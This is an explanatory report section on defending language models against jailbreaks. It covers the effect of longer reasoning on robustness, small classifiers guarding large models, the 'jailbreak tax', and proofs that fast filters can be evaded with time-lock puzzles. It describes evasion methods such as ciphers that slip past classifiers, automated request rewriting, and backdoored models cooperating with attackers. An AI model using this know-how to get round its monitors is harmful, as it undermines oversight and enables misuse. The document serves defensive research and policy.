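The defender can also use more computing on each answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, had two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer before answering, without any extra training against the attacks.

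When the rule was clear, enough reasoning brought the attacks' success rate towards zero in most tests. In one test, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage designed to make them give a wrong answer. In another, they had to answer a question using a web page that contained hostile instructions.

Longer reasoning helped much less with requests for dangerous information. An automated attacker that rewrote each request usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. It often succeeded by removing any sign of bad intent, so even with more reasoning the model had no clear reason to refuse. Reasoning did help against a collection of known jailbreaks, so the weakness seems to lie in ambiguous requests more than in jailbreaks generally.

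Human attackers also found the model somewhat harder to break when it reasoned more. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks. If attempts at each level succeeded independently with a fixed probability, the difference between the lowest and highest levels would be barely large enough to rule out chance.

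If each attempt takes 10 minutes and the red-teamer's time costs $150 an hour, the highest level of reasoning would raise the cost of a successful jailbreak from $275 to $565. If it also doubled the cost of running the model, a developer with ten billion exchanges a year at one cent each would pay another $100 million. No developer would buy that much reasoning for safety alone, but longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, so the developer may get the protection at no extra cost from computing its customers already want.

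In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern in 12 open-weight models. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, and another model refused about 70% of them at every limit.

Longer reasoning made models less safe when attackers could read it. While reasoning, a model may consider a hostile instruction or write down a secret that it then leaves out of its answer. Each additional token is another chance to do so, so the risk accumulates as it does over repeated attempts. Assuming each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, 100 tokens will do so about 1% of the time and 16,000 tokens about 80% of the time. One model that Wu and colleagues tested kept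 injected instructions out of its reasoning about 90% of the time at the shortest reasoning limit, but less than 20% of the time at the longest.

Many providers hide the full reasoning from users, which removes most of this problem for hosted models. Providers can still read the reasoning to look for misuse, but the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for monitoring.

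Extra reasoning may also widen the differences in robustness between developers' models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a 2025 study of several models and kinds of attack, found that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. The proposed explanation is that reasoning helps a model apply its rules when the components of an attack resemble its training data. If so, a developer that has done little adversarial training would get little protection from longer reasoning.

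### Small classifiers guarding large models

Most classifiers are much smaller than the models they protect. Anthropic, for example, has trained classifiers from its small Haiku models to guard the much larger Claude Opus 4. As the difference in ability between the classifier and the model grows, an attacker may find a language or code that the model can interpret but the classifier can't. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable system could become easier to attack in this way if its monitor doesn't improve too.

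Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. But a classifier can block a message without understanding it. Anthropic trains its classifiers to treat attempts to set up a code as suspicious, and most of the ciphers in the study almost never got past the company's live classifier. A few elaborate ones got past it on 52% to 92% of 25 harmful biology requests. Blocking every unreadable message would stop those too, but it would also block some messages from people who work with encoded data or write in rare languages.

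The developer could instead use a much larger classifier as the second stage of a cascade. If it read only 5.5% of exchanges, as in Anthropic's latest system, and cost as much per exchange as the protected model, it would add about 5.5% to the computing bill. But a small text classifier in the first stage could still miss the attack.

A linear probe avoids part of this problem because it reads the model's own activations. If the model has decoded a message, those activations should contain some trace of its meaning, even if a smaller model could not have understood the text. Probes should therefore keep up with the models they monitor better than small text classifiers do, although nobody has published a test of this across several generations of models.

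### What a successful jailbreak is worth

An attacker who gets past every safeguard may still get a poor answer. Researchers call the loss of quality the jailbreak tax. They usually measure it with harmless questions that have known answers:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split a request into scattered fragments and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first attack and to 49% under the second, relative drops of 56% and 34%. Each question has four possible answers, so the score under the first attack was only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

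Zhu and colleagues tested whether developers can count on better classifiers to force attackers into more convoluted jailbreaks with a higher jailbreak tax, meaning a greater loss of model performance. They used 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. The average tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum level of reasoning.

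Jailbreaks reduced the performance of stronger models less, largely because these models are better at following complicated instructions. Haiku often failed to decode the question at all, while Opus could decode it and still have enough capacity left to answer. Even under a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 did better on all five tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one. For an attacker, using a jailbroken leading model may therefore be like using an unguarded model from a few months earlier.

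In the report's first worked example, each use of an attack cost $15 and was worth $20. If the tax reduces an answer's value proportionally, a 33.1% tax lowers it to about $13.40 and the attack loses money, while a 7.7% tax lowers it to about $18.50 and the attack remains profitable. The stronger model's answers would probably also be worth more than $20 before the tax.

The most effective attack in the study was UK AISI's automated one, which cost about $330 to run against an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. It got past the live classifier on 92% to 100% of the 25 biology requests, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Versions that evaded the classifier more thoroughly didn't degrade the answers any further. A strong attack therefore need not make a model much less accurate. The test covered only the classifier, without account bans or monitoring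 across exchanges, so it doesn't show whether the attack would work in ordinary use.

The tax remains higher for difficult reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary test with a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals, jailbreaks reduced performance on a longer agentic task by an average of 40%. Small losses can accumulate over many steps. If a jailbreak made each of 20 necessary steps 7.7% less likely to succeed, the whole task would succeed only a fifth as often.

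Not every jailbreak makes a model perform much worse. The best one from OpenAI's automated red-teaming lowered GPT-5.6's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks by less than one percentage point. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a drop in performance unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

The evidence covers only Claude models and uses harmless biology questions in place of dangerous ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against current classifiers, so the average jailbreak tax includes many attacks that nobody could use. The trend still looks bad for defenders, because a model that gets better at following complicated instructions will also get better at following complicated jailbreaks. An attacker can also test several jailbreaks on harmless questions and choose the one with the lowest tax.

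### What theory rules out

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient filter can stop every attack, however much the developer spends.

Their main result uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographically hide a message so that anyone can create the puzzle quickly but opening it takes a long, fixed computation. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model runs long enough to open the puzzle and follow the instructions, but a much faster filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

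The proof requires that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals during use. Innocent prompts must also be varied enough to hide the puzzle among them, and the filter must let nearly all innocent prompts through. Ball and colleagues prove only that a vulnerable model exists, by building one for the purpose, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived.

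They also prove two stronger results, which hold even if the filter takes much longer but require the model to cooperate with the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the attacker uses the model's public key. A model with a deliberately planted back door might work this way, but an ordinary commercial model is not set up to cooperate with its users like this.

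A further theorem shows that a filter that reads both the prompt and the answer can be unable to tell a harmful answer from a safe one, even if it has more computing power than the model. This requires harm that is very hard to recognise. A business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers might be an example. Instructions for making a known nerve agent are much easier to recognise, at least when they are in readable form.

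The assumption about speed holds for today's classifiers, which are designed to be fast. A developer could avoid this assumption by running a filter as slow as the model on every exchange, but that would roughly double the computing bill. A cascade wouldn't be enough, because its first stage is the kind of fast filter that the theorem shows can be evaded.

The assumption about internals no longer always holds. Anthropic's probes and OpenAI's newer classifiers read the protected model's activations, so the proof doesn't apply to them, though they may still miss a hidden request.

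Real models also aren't built to open time-lock puzzles, though an agent that can write and run its own programs resembles the model in the proof more than a chatbot does. Ball and colleagues warn against dismissing contrived attacks, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that looked artificial until a thief used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. The ciphers that Opus could read and Haiku couldn't are a mild, practical version of the same weakness.

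The theorems show that some attack can get past a filter, but not how much it would cost an attacker to find one against a real product. An imperfect defence can still make most attacks unprofitable. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't leave all judgement to external filters and have to build some into the model itself, but their proofs don't show whether training can do that reliably.
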